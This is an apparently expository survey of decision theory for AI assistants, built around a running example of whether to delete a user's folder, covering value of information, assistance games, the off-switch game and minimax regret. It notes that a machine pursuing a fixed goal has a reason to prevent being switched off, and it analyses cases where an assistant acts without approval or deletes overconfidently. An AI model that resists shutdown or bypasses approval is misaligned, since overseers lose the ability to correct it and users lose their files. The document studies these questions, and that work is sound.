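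The theorem is named after I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued for it with a series of bets.

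Even a free answer is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the answer is. For example, searching for complaints about a full disk moves the probability of deletion from 0.75 to either 0.9 or 0.7. If the assistant isn't going to ask the user, it will archive the folder at all three probabilities. If it can ask at a cost of 2 dollars, it will ask at all three.

*Proactive Service Agents* adds that an answer can matter because it changes what the assistant is authorized to do. Suppose the assistant is certain that the user wants the folder deleted, but the system won't let it delete anything without approval. If the user says "yes," the assistant learns nothing new about the user's intent, but it can now delete the folder, which is the best action. An assistant that considered only its uncertainty about the user's intent would see no reason to ask.

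### The conditions behind the proof

The proof rests on conditions that can fail in practice. One is that asking doesn't change which actions are available or how well they work. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The condition also fails if an assistant stops to ask about a refundable ticket and the last one sells while it waits.

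Schwarz's example is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Someone who would enjoy the novel has reason to refuse a free plot summary, because it would spoil the suspense. The harm comes only from knowing the plot, since the plot is the same either way. An assistant choosing a film for its user would spoil the suspense in the same way by asking, "Do you mind if the detective turns out to be the murderer?"

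The assistant must also revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then deliberately picks the worst option. The realistic worry is a language model whose probabilities are inconsistent, like the one whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.9 if it finds a complaint about the disk and to 0.8 if it doesn't. Archiving is worth 14 dollars before the search. If a quarter of users complain, archiving would be worth an average of only 13.40 dollars afterwards, so free evidence seems to cost the user 60 cents. Errors in the other direction are harder to spot, because they make a useless question look valuable. A designer who finds a negative value for a free answer knows that there is a problem with the probabilities or that one of the other conditions has failed.

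Another condition is that the assistant has the same list of actions before and after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model draft possible actions afresh each time, so the best one may be missing. They prove that asking is still worthwhile if the gain from the answer is at least as large as the expected shortfall from missing the best action. In the Harbour case, rewards run from −1,000 to 20 dollars, a range of 1,020. If each draft has a 20 per cent chance of missing the best action, three independent drafts all miss it with probability 0.008, and the expected shortfall could be as much as 8.16 dollars. The answer is worth only 7.20 dollars, so three drafts don't guarantee a benefit. Four drafts do, because they reduce the maximum expected shortfall to about 1.63 dollars.

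The theorem also requires the assistant to have definite probabilities. If the assistant can only put the probability of deletion between 80 and 95 per cent, it has what philosophers call an imprecise belief. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't generalize to such beliefs under the existing rules for acting on them. The calculation also changes when users give wrong answers or correct the assistant after it has acted.

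### What a safer step does to the value of a question

Compare the two versions of the Harbour decision at a belief of 0.9:

| | Without archiving | With archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Best action without asking | Nothing, worth 0 | Archive, worth 12.80 |
| Expected value after a free answer | 18 | 20 |
| Value of the answer | 18 | 7.20 |
| Value after the 2-dollar cost | 16 | 5.20 |
| Beliefs at which asking pays | 0.1 to 0.998 | 0.25 to 0.998 |

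If the assistant can't archive, its only sensible choice before asking is to do nothing, so the answer lets 90 out of 100 users gain 20 dollars, an average of 18 dollars per user. Archiving gives those users most of that benefit without a question, which lowers the average value of the answer to 7.20 dollars. It also reduces the user's average loss from an assistant that never asks, from 16 dollars to 5.20.

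If the question cost 8 dollars, perhaps because it held up the work overnight, it wouldn't be worth asking, however likely the user was to want deletion. Archiving is 8 dollars worse than the best result if the user wanted the folder deleted, and no worse if the user wanted it kept, so even a perfect answer can't add more than 8 dollars. The most it can add is 7.94 dollars, when the probability that the user wants deletion is about 0.992 and archiving and deleting are equally good.

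This gives a designer a test that needs no probabilities. The designer finds the reading on which the safer step falls furthest short of the ideal action, then compares that shortfall with the burden of asking the question. If the burden is greater, the assistant should take the safer step, or a better one, without asking. The test depends on having listed every serious reading, because the safer step may not be safe on one that nobody thought of. For example, if a nightly program reads its data from the Harbour folder, even archiving the folder will break the program.

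A safer step lowers the value of a question when the assistant would take that step without asking, but it can raise the value when the assistant would otherwise do something else. Suppose the folder has a backup. Deleting is then the best action without asking, worth $17, whether or not the assistant can archive. If it can't archive, a free answer raises the value to $18, a gain of $1, so a question that costs $2 isn't worth asking. If it can archive, a free answer raises the value to $20, a gain of $3, and the same question is worth asking because the assistant has something useful to do for users who say "keep it".

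### Acting when 90 per cent sure

The simplest substitute for this calculation is a fixed rule such as "act when you are 90 per cent sure". In the original Harbour case, without a backup, an assistant following this rule deletes the folder, at an expected loss of 82 dollars. Asking has an expected gain of 18 dollars, so the rule costs the user 100 dollars on average.

Horvitz's method also produces thresholds, but it derives them from the stakes. A company that adopts the 90 per cent rule for every task in effect assumes that a mistake is never more than nine times as bad as a question. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure of the right action for each of ten users and acts without asking. On average, it spares nine of them a needless question, which saves 18 dollars at 2 dollars each, and takes the wrong action for the tenth. The rule therefore makes sense only if the wrong action leaves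 the tenth user no more than 18 dollars worse off than being asked would. In the Harbour case, it leaves that user 1,018 dollars worse off, because they lose 1,000 dollars instead of gaining 18.

Dong and colleagues give an example of the rule failing in both directions. They compared an agent that asked questions until it was 90 per cent confident with one that used the value of information. In their guessing game, the right animal earned one point and each question deducted 0.05 points. The value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, only 55 per cent confident in its guess of an alpaca, because another question was worth no more than the deduction. The other agent went on to question 17 and still guessed alpaca, which was right. Its nine extra questions lost it 0.45 points, nearly half the point it earned for the correct answer.

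In a medical case where the right diagnosis earned ten points, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, fourteen times the penalty for asking it. It continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation. Dong and colleagues chose these two conversations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the confidence rule goes wrong.

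### Counting bits

Another common approach is to ask whichever question removes the most uncertainty. Researchers measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, the formula is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If the assistant assigns a 90 per cent probability to the user wanting deletion and 10 per cent to archiving, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.47 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces this uncertainty.

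Now suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user wants it to start with the oldest files or the largest. It considers these equally probable, regardless of whether the user wants the folder deleted or archived. It therefore has four possible readings of the request, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and a total uncertainty of 1.47 bits.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value of the answer |
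|---|---|---|
| Oldest files first or largest first? | 1 bit | $0 |
| Delete or archive? | 0.47 bits | $7.20 |

An assistant that chooses questions by how many bits of information the answers provide will first ask what order to process the files in. The folder ends up in the same state either way and the user doesn't care how long the job takes, so the user spends 2 dollars on an answer that is worth nothing. The assistant may then ask the question that could have made the user better off, or it may never ask it.

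Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the reward for a task is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the user's true intent, asking carries no penalty, and acting brings no further information. Under that reward, the assistant would succeed by becoming certain of the user's intent, whatever it then did with the folder. This suits a guessing game, where knowing the answer is the whole task, but it suits an assistant badly when much of what it could learn about its user has no effect on the result.

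### Looking one step ahead

Both 2026 methods calculate the value of a question as if the assistant had to act immediately after the answer. This approach, called one-step lookahead, makes the calculation manageable but can miss the value of two questions that are useful only together.

Suppose the Harbour user is on holiday and has left instructions to delete the folder if the designer and the bookkeeper both have copies of their own files, and to archive it otherwise. In 90 cases out of 100, both have copies. In five, only the designer lacks copies, and in the other five, only the bookkeeper does. A message to either person costs 2 dollars.

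If the designer answers yes, the probability that deletion is right rises from 0.9 to 90 ÷ 95, or 0.947. Without another answer, the assistant should still archive, because deleting is better than archiving only when that probability is above 0.992. If the designer answers no, it should certainly archive. Since the assistant archives either way, the designer's answer alone is worth zero, and so is the bookkeeper's. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore finds that neither message is worth 2 dollars and archives the folder.

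The two answers together settle the matter and are worth 7.20 dollars. The assistant can skip the second message if the first reply is no, so the expected cost of asking is 3.90 dollars. One-step lookahead misses the resulting gain of 3.30 dollars. Choosing messages only by how much uncertainty they remove would work better here. The designer's answer removes 0.29 bits, so the assistant would send the first message, and after a yes the second would be worth sending by any method.

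If the inputs are right, the only mistake one-step lookahead can make about whether to ask is to act too soon. The option of asking more later can increase a first question's value but can't reduce it, so a question that passes the one-step test is better than acting at once. It may not be the best first question, though, and a question that fails the test may still be worth asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step estimate is "myopic" and call for efficient ways to look further ahead. Each additional step takes much more computing. In their question-answering test, the program considers five questions and simulates an answer to each from users with five different intents, for a total of 25 simulated conversations before every decision. Looking two steps ahead in the same way would take 625, and three steps more than 15,000. When one person can answer both questions,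 combining them takes less computing. If the user were available, the assistant could ask whether the designer and the bookkeeper both have their files, and one-step lookahead would give that question its full value of 7.20 dollars.

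## Allowing for users who correct, err or know less than the agent

The calculation of what a question is worth assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the matter ends once the assistant has acted. But users sometimes misread a question or lack a fact needed to answer it well. They also complain when an action is wrong, which gives the assistant a second chance. To account for this, the assistant needs a model of how its user behaves.

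### Two players, one goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the kind of model that researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, though the robot can just as well be a program that deletes files. They act over a series of steps, and at each step both receive the same reward:

R(s, h, a; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h is what the human does, a is what the robot does, and θ is what the human wants. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ, and both see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. In the Harbour case, θ is either "wants the folder deleted" or "wants it kept", s is whether the folder is in place, archived or gone, and the rewards are the dollar values used so far.

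The paper aimed to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. If a robot watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted the goal it inferred, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot aims from the start to maximize the human's reward, and only has to learn what that reward depends on.

The older method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why a sensible person wouldn't. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if every preference is equally likely, most people who make two paperclips prefer them more strongly than this person does,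 so the robot would respond with 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If they make one of each, their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

A user who adds "the client may come back" to an instruction about a folder is doing the same thing. The extra words take a few seconds to type and don't directly affect the folder, but they change what the assistant does with it.

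### Planning around a model of the user

In a game, each player's best move depends on what the other will do. A designer can simplify the problem by fixing a model of the user, which gives the probability of everything the user might say or do for each possible intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which it acts step by step while part of the situation, the user's intent, stays hidden. The Harbour folder has three possible states and the user has two possible intents, so the assistant has six combinations to plan for.

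After each step, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, just as it does after an answer to a question. But now everything the user does counts as evidence, including doing nothing.

Whether an assistant should act on a user's silence depends on how likely the user is to have seen its message. Suppose it writes, "I'll delete this folder in ten minutes unless you object," to 1,000 users, of whom 900 want the folder deleted and say nothing. If 95 of the other 100 object in time, 905 users are silent and 99.4 per cent of them want deletion. That is just above the 99.2 per cent at which deleting becomes better than archiving, so the assistant should delete the folder. If only 80 object, because the other 20 are at lunch and miss the message, 97.8 per cent of the silent users want deletion and the assistant should archive the folder.

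The assistant can learn from corrections too. If the user restores a project folder that the assistant deleted, the assistant should think it less likely that the user wants the next one deleted. It can also plan a small, reversible step mainly to see how the user reacts.

The resulting plan is best for the modeled user, who may differ from the actual user. Finding the exact best plan even for the modeled user takes too much computation, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

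### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

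Call the action's value to the human U. The human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives the human whichever is better, U or 0. Without waiting, the robot has to choose on its average estimate of U. The gain from deferring to the human is therefore:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

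E is the expected value. The gain can't be negative, because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. If U could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than zero.

In the Harbour case without archiving, U is 20 dollars with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. The average of max(U, 0) is 0.9 × 20, or 18. The average of U is −82, so without waiting the assistant's best option is to do nothing, worth 0. The gain from waiting is therefore 18 dollars. This equals the value of a free and truthful answer, because the user gives the assistant the same information by allowing or stopping the deletion as by answering the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their proof "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information can't hurt.

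Deferring helps even when the assistant is almost sure what the user wants. If the probability that the user wants the folder deleted is 0.999, the gain from deferring is still 1 dollar. But waiting is free in this game. If each question cost 2 dollars, the assistant would delete the folder without asking.

The result also requires the user's decision to be related to U. If a random power cut stopped the assistant one time in ten, waiting to see whether it came would have no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning.

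*The Off-Switch Game* includes a calculation in which a robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty about what the user wants matches the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces its value, and the reduction is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. This is a reason not to make an assistant as uncertain as possible, although an overconfident one is hard to correct.

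### Users who answer wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler a red shut-off button, because the car can find its way and the toddler has no idea when to press the button. Whether a machine should defer to a person depends on how uncertain the machine is and how often the person is wrong.

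To study this, they use a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more random the human's choices are. Mistakes are common when little is at stake and become very rare as the stakes rise. This describes a choice between two similar sandwiches well but the approval of computer commands badly. A user with a 5 per cent chance of allowing a deletion that costs 1,000 dollars has a β of about 340 and would refuse a deletion worth 20 dollars to them nearly half the time. Anthropic's testers instead approved nearly everything, including, in most cases, the one dangerous command.

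Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this restriction. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the pattern of the human's errors. These are the probability p that the action is good, its average value G if it is good and −B if it is bad, and the chances r and q that the human decides correctly in each case. The three options are worth:

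- switching off: 0
- acting at once: pG − (1 − p)B
- deferring: prG − (1 − p)(1 − q)B

The printed theorem has q where the last line has 1 − q, but the proof correctly uses 1 − q. The last term is the loss from bad actions that the human lets through.

Suppose Harbour users answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whichever result they want. Without archiving, deferring is then worth (0.9 × 0.95 × 20) − (0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000), or 12.10 dollars. That is less than the 18 dollars it would be worth if users never erred, but far more than the 2-dollar cost of the question, so the assistant should still ask.

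If the assistant can archive the folder, the answer changes. Of 1,000 users who receive the question:

| What the user wants | What the user says | Users | What the assistant does | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | "Delete" | 855 | Deletes | 20 |
| Deleted | "Keep" | 45 | Archives | 12 |
| Kept | "Keep" | 95 | Archives | 20 |
| Kept | "Delete" | 5 | Deletes | −1,000 |

The average is 14.54 dollars, and archiving without asking is worth 12.80. The question is therefore worth 1.74 dollars, less than its cost of 2, so the assistant should archive the folder without asking. With truthful answers, the question was worth 7.20 dollars. An error rate of about 4.8 per cent is enough to make the question not worth asking. If archiving were not an option, the error rate would have to be nearly 14 per cent.

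Almost all the loss comes from the last row, the five users who wrongly say "delete". They lose 1,020 dollars each compared with a correct answer, 5,100 in all. The 45 who wrongly say "keep" lose 8 dollars each, 360 in all. A designer should therefore worry less about the overall error rate than about wrong "delete" answers. If a clearer warning reduced these from five to one, the question would be worth 5.82 dollars, even if the 45 still wrongly said "keep".

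The assistant could also ask everyone who says "delete" to confirm it, at a further cost of 2 dollars. If users make mistakes on the second question independently of the first, only one user in 4,000 loses a folder they wanted. After all costs, this plan is worth 15.32 dollars, more than archiving. The independence assumption is weak, though. A user who clicked the wrong button will probably catch it the second time, but one who has mixed up the Harbour folder with another project will confirm the mistake.

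Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the 2017 model by Wängberg and colleagues treats a user who errs as a rational player trying to get the worst result. This is an odd way to describe an accidental mistake, such as misreading a dialog box, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with two choices a mistake always means picking the worse one.

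Their other objection carries more weight. In the 2017 model, the robot never learns anything about the human's preferences. In theirs, the human first sends a message, a set of past choices such as which of two risottos had the better amount of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or let the human decide. When messages are free, they prove the following:

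| | Robot is certain what the human wants | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as any other option | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

If a robot is penalized for sending messages, it never defers when it is certain of what the human wants, even if the human never errs. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize messages. A designer can follow this advice for an emergency stop, which people seldom use. It is harder to follow for everyday questions, because reading them takes the user's time even if the penalty is set to zero.

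They also simulated 1,000 humans who each revealed 30 choices, with some mistakes. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and how precisely they calculated that uncertainty made little difference. An agent that writes the most likely command without considering other readings is much like the robot that never deferred.

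### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

A careful, rational user can still give a bad answer for lack of information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. Their example is again about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

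| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Code for version 2.0 crashes the older system, while code for version 1.0 merely fails on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the user can only approve or refuse. If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because approving would lose 1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 approves, because approving would gain 2 on average. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average over the four combinations. The best plan, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run the version 1.0 code without asking and to wait only when it has the version 2.0 code. So even an assistant that has the same goals as its user, and whose user never makes a mistake, should sometimes act without approval.

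Part of the explanation is that the user knows so little when approving. If the assistant could add, "This code works only on version 2.0," the user would approve exactly when the versions match, and the result would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has seen, the listener can make the decision with no loss. Similarly, the assistant can always leave the decision to a user who already knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to a user who knows nothing it doesn't.

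Between these extremes, the assistant's behaviour is harder to predict. More information never lowers the value the user and assistant can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less often when the user knows more, and others in which it defers less often when it knows less itself. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also make the assistant defer less often. A company therefore can't assume that showing users more detail will make its agent ask more often.

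All these results assume that the user is rational, that deciding takes no effort and that there is only one round. Even so, they point to a common fault in approval prompts, which is leaving out facts the user needs. Suppose the assistant has discovered that a nightly program reads its data from the Harbour folder, and the user has forgotten this. If the assistant asks only "Delete or archive?", the user will answer honestly, and either answer will break the program. If the question mentions the program, the user can combine that fact with what they already know.

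### Corrections after acting

Many wrong actions aren't final, because the user can complain and the assistant can try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add this possibility to the comparison between asking and acting:

- value of acting = value of the action + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction
- value of asking = expected value of acting on the answer − cost of the question and answer

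If the user accepts the action, there is no second attempt and nothing to add. When users can correct the assistant, they may also do so after it asks a question, since they can still object to what it does with the answer.

Suppose deleted files stay recoverable for a month. Every user who wanted to keep the Harbour folder notices that it is gone and complains, and the assistant restores the files and archives them. The trouble costs the user 5 dollars, leaving them with 15 instead of 20. Deleting at once is now worth (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 15), or 19.50 dollars. A perfect answer would give every user 20 dollars, so the question is worth only 0.50. Asking costs 2 dollars, so the assistant should delete the folder without asking.

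A question takes every user's time, while a correction takes time only from users for whom the assistant guessed wrong. For 100 users, questions would cost 200 dollars and corrections 50. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own tests, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct it.

But the argument depends on users noticing wrong deletions before the month is up. If they notice only 80 per cent of them, deleting at once is worth −0.80 dollars, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking is worth 18 dollars if users answer truthfully. Deleting at once is better than asking only if users notice more than 98.5 per cent of wrong deletions.

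The assistant can also take a safer step first and let the user correct it. In the original case, where deletion is permanent, it could archive the folder and tell the user. Users who wanted the folder deleted could then reply "no, delete it", which costs them 2 dollars. If they all do, archiving first is worth 18.20 dollars, slightly more than asking, because the ten users in a hundred who wanted the folder kept don't have to do anything. The advantage disappears if fewer than about 96 per cent of those who wanted it deleted reply. But a user who doesn't reply loses only a few dollars, whereas one who doesn't notice a wrong deletion loses the folder.

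In their main tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users who corrected every answer that missed their intent. They ran a separate test with an "inattentive" simulated user, but the task was still answering questions, where mistakes don't destroy anything.

### Solving larger games

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds. The players earn a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose a point for each incorrect one.

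A standard training method taught the assistant to build almost nothing, because most of its blocks early in training were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they trained a neural network to predict the design and the person's next moves, then used a search program to plan from those predictions. In tests with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses, this assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person placed or removed from 200 to 158.

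The assistant also needed a realistic model of the person. The researchers compared eight, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Models that assumed near-perfect play completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow, completing about 40 per cent in ten minutes, while people completed 80 per cent. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest to human speed, and the researchers used it to train the assistant they tested with people.

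In that test, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated each helper from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones. This behaviour, which nobody had programmed, follows from treating the participant's action as evidence about the design.

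The result shows that a program can learn to play a large assistance game usefully with real people, but in a setting that favours guessing. A wrong block loses as much as a right one gains, so by Horvitz's formula the threshold for placing a block is a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.98 for deleting the Harbour folder rather than leaving it alone. The assistant also can't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which chat messages are the moves, one model plays the user and another judges whether the task is done, but they leave building it to future work.

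Two theory papers from July 2026 look for games that are easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines a robot that misunderstands its user because it takes their actions too literally. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person's next block has to go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second. The person wants the first shape and puts the block on the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time. If it gave the first shape a probability of 0.2 beforehand, it raises that to 0.33 and still builds the second shape. When the initial probability is below one third, no placement of that block will get the robot to build the first shape.

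In their solution, the robot assumes that the person knows it is watching and acts accordingly. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so when the person puts it on the side, the robot becomes certain after that single move that they want the first shape. An assistant could reason about words in the same way. A user who wanted the Harbour folder permanently deleted could have written "delete", so "clean up" probably means something milder.

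This solves the whole game only if every goal has its own signal and sending that signal doesn't lower the person's payoff. The proof also applies to the limit where both players are perfectly rational, and the only test is a simulation of the block example. Many people write "clean up" without considering what else they could have written, and an assistant that reads a hidden message into their choice of words will be confidently wrong about what some of them mean. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more strongly to what the person does, which makes it easier to steer.

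In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have to develop a common language. In each round the human has a new preference and takes an action, which the assistant sees and responds to. The researchers give both players learning methods that run in a reasonable time. With these methods, the players' long-run average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what they would have got from the best pair of fixed strategies. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

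The guarantee requires finite lists of preferences and actions, and a sequence of preferences that doesn't depend on what the assistant does. The human must also follow the prescribed learning method, which no real user will do. The assistant must see the reward after every round, so it would have to know about the missing folder the user hasn't noticed yet.

Rewards in this model range from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. An assistant that earned 63 per cent of a perfect score on the Harbour folder would satisfy the guarantee but lose its user about 355 dollars per folder on average.

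## Deciding when a mistake cannot be undone or the estimates may be wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that the Harbour user wants the folder deleted, but the assistant believes 0.999. As in the off-switch game, it then values an answer at only about 1 dollar, less than the 2 dollars a question costs, so it deletes the folder without asking.

The assistant expects deleting to be worth 18.98 dollars, but the true figure is still −82. Asking would have been worth 18, so the overconfidence costs the user 100 dollars on average. The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but the inflated probability makes deleting look safe and asking look useless.

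The harm from overconfidence depends on how much the outcomes differ in value. A right deletion and a wrong one differ by 1,020 dollars, so each percentage point of overconfidence makes deleting look 10.20 dollars better than it is. With a backup, they differ by only 30 dollars, so each point makes deleting look 30 cents better. The overconfident assistant would still delete without asking, but the user would be only 1 dollar worse off than if it had asked.

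A large loss also makes the probability of a mistake harder to check. Without a backup, deleting is better than asking only if fewer than 1 in 510 deletions are wrong. To be 95 per cent sure of that, a developer would need about 1,530 similar cases in which the assistant was always right. Few developers will have such records, and models' stated confidence is often much too high.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives another reason to distrust very small probabilities. An estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and unsound reasoning may be much more common than the event being estimated. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant has misunderstood the situation, perhaps by confusing two projects, and that one deletion in five would then be wrong. The overall risk is (0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.2), or about 1.1 per cent. That is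 eleven times the assistant's own estimate of 0.1 per cent, and enough to make asking the best choice. If the assistant had estimated the risk at 10 per cent, the same correction would have raised it only to 10.5 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is a guess, but it is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

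### Choosing by worst-case regret

One remedy is to leave the probabilities out. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a rule called minimax regret for a program that is unsure what its user values. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been. For an action a and a possible intent i:

regret(a, i) = (highest value of any action under i) − U(a, i)

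The assistant finds the largest regret each action could have under any intent, then picks the action for which that figure is smallest. In the Harbour case, the best result is worth 20 dollars on either reading:

| What the assistant does | Regret if the user wanted it deleted | Regret if the user wanted it kept | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Archive | 8 | 0 | 8 |
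| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, then do as told | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Asking has the smallest regret until a question costs more than 8 dollars, the same limit as in the earlier test for a safer step. The choice is the same whether the assistant estimates the probability at 0.9 or 0.999, and whether the files are worth 500 dollars or 5,000, so the assistant doesn't need an accurate figure for either.

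Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It gives the same answer here, but it can go wrong when one possibility is bad whatever the assistant does. Suppose that in some unlikely situation the user loses 1,999 dollars if the assistant does nothing and 2,000 dollars otherwise. Under maximin, the assistant then does nothing for every user, just to save one dollar in that situation. Minimax regret counts only the one dollar that asking would lose there compared with doing nothing, so the assistant still asks.

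An assistant can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that questions its user until the largest regret is acceptable or further questions would be too burdensome. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions about whether an outcome is worth at least a given amount, because people find it very hard to put exact numbers on their preferences. They found that a program could often choose well with only rough bounds on what the user wanted.

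One objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how unlikely a reading is. Suppose a user asks the assistant to delete a temporary file, and there is one chance in a million that they mean something worth 1,000 dollars to them. The largest regret from deleting is still 1,020 dollars, so the assistant asks. If a million users make the request, they spend 2 million dollars' worth of time on questions that prevent a single loss of about 1,000 dollars.

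The usual reply is to count only plausible readings. This works if plausibility can be judged without the probability estimate that was in doubt. An overconfident assistant that gives "keep it" one chance in a thousand might drop that reading from the list of plausible ones and delete the folder. Building the list from what other users have meant by the same words would be safer. If one in ten people who say "clean up" want their files kept, that reading stays on the list however sure the assistant is about this user.

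*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) offers a compromise. In its example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down the stairs and breaks either one, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't.

| What the robot does | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
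| Go back for new ones | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

If the robot maximizes expected utility, it should count only when the two possibilities are almost exactly equally likely. A shift to 51 per cent either way is enough to change the decision. If it uses minimax regret, it should always count. That is sensible when the robot has no idea how far it fell, but if it had good reason to be 90 per cent sure that only one cupcake was broken, counting would lower its score by about 4,000 points on average.

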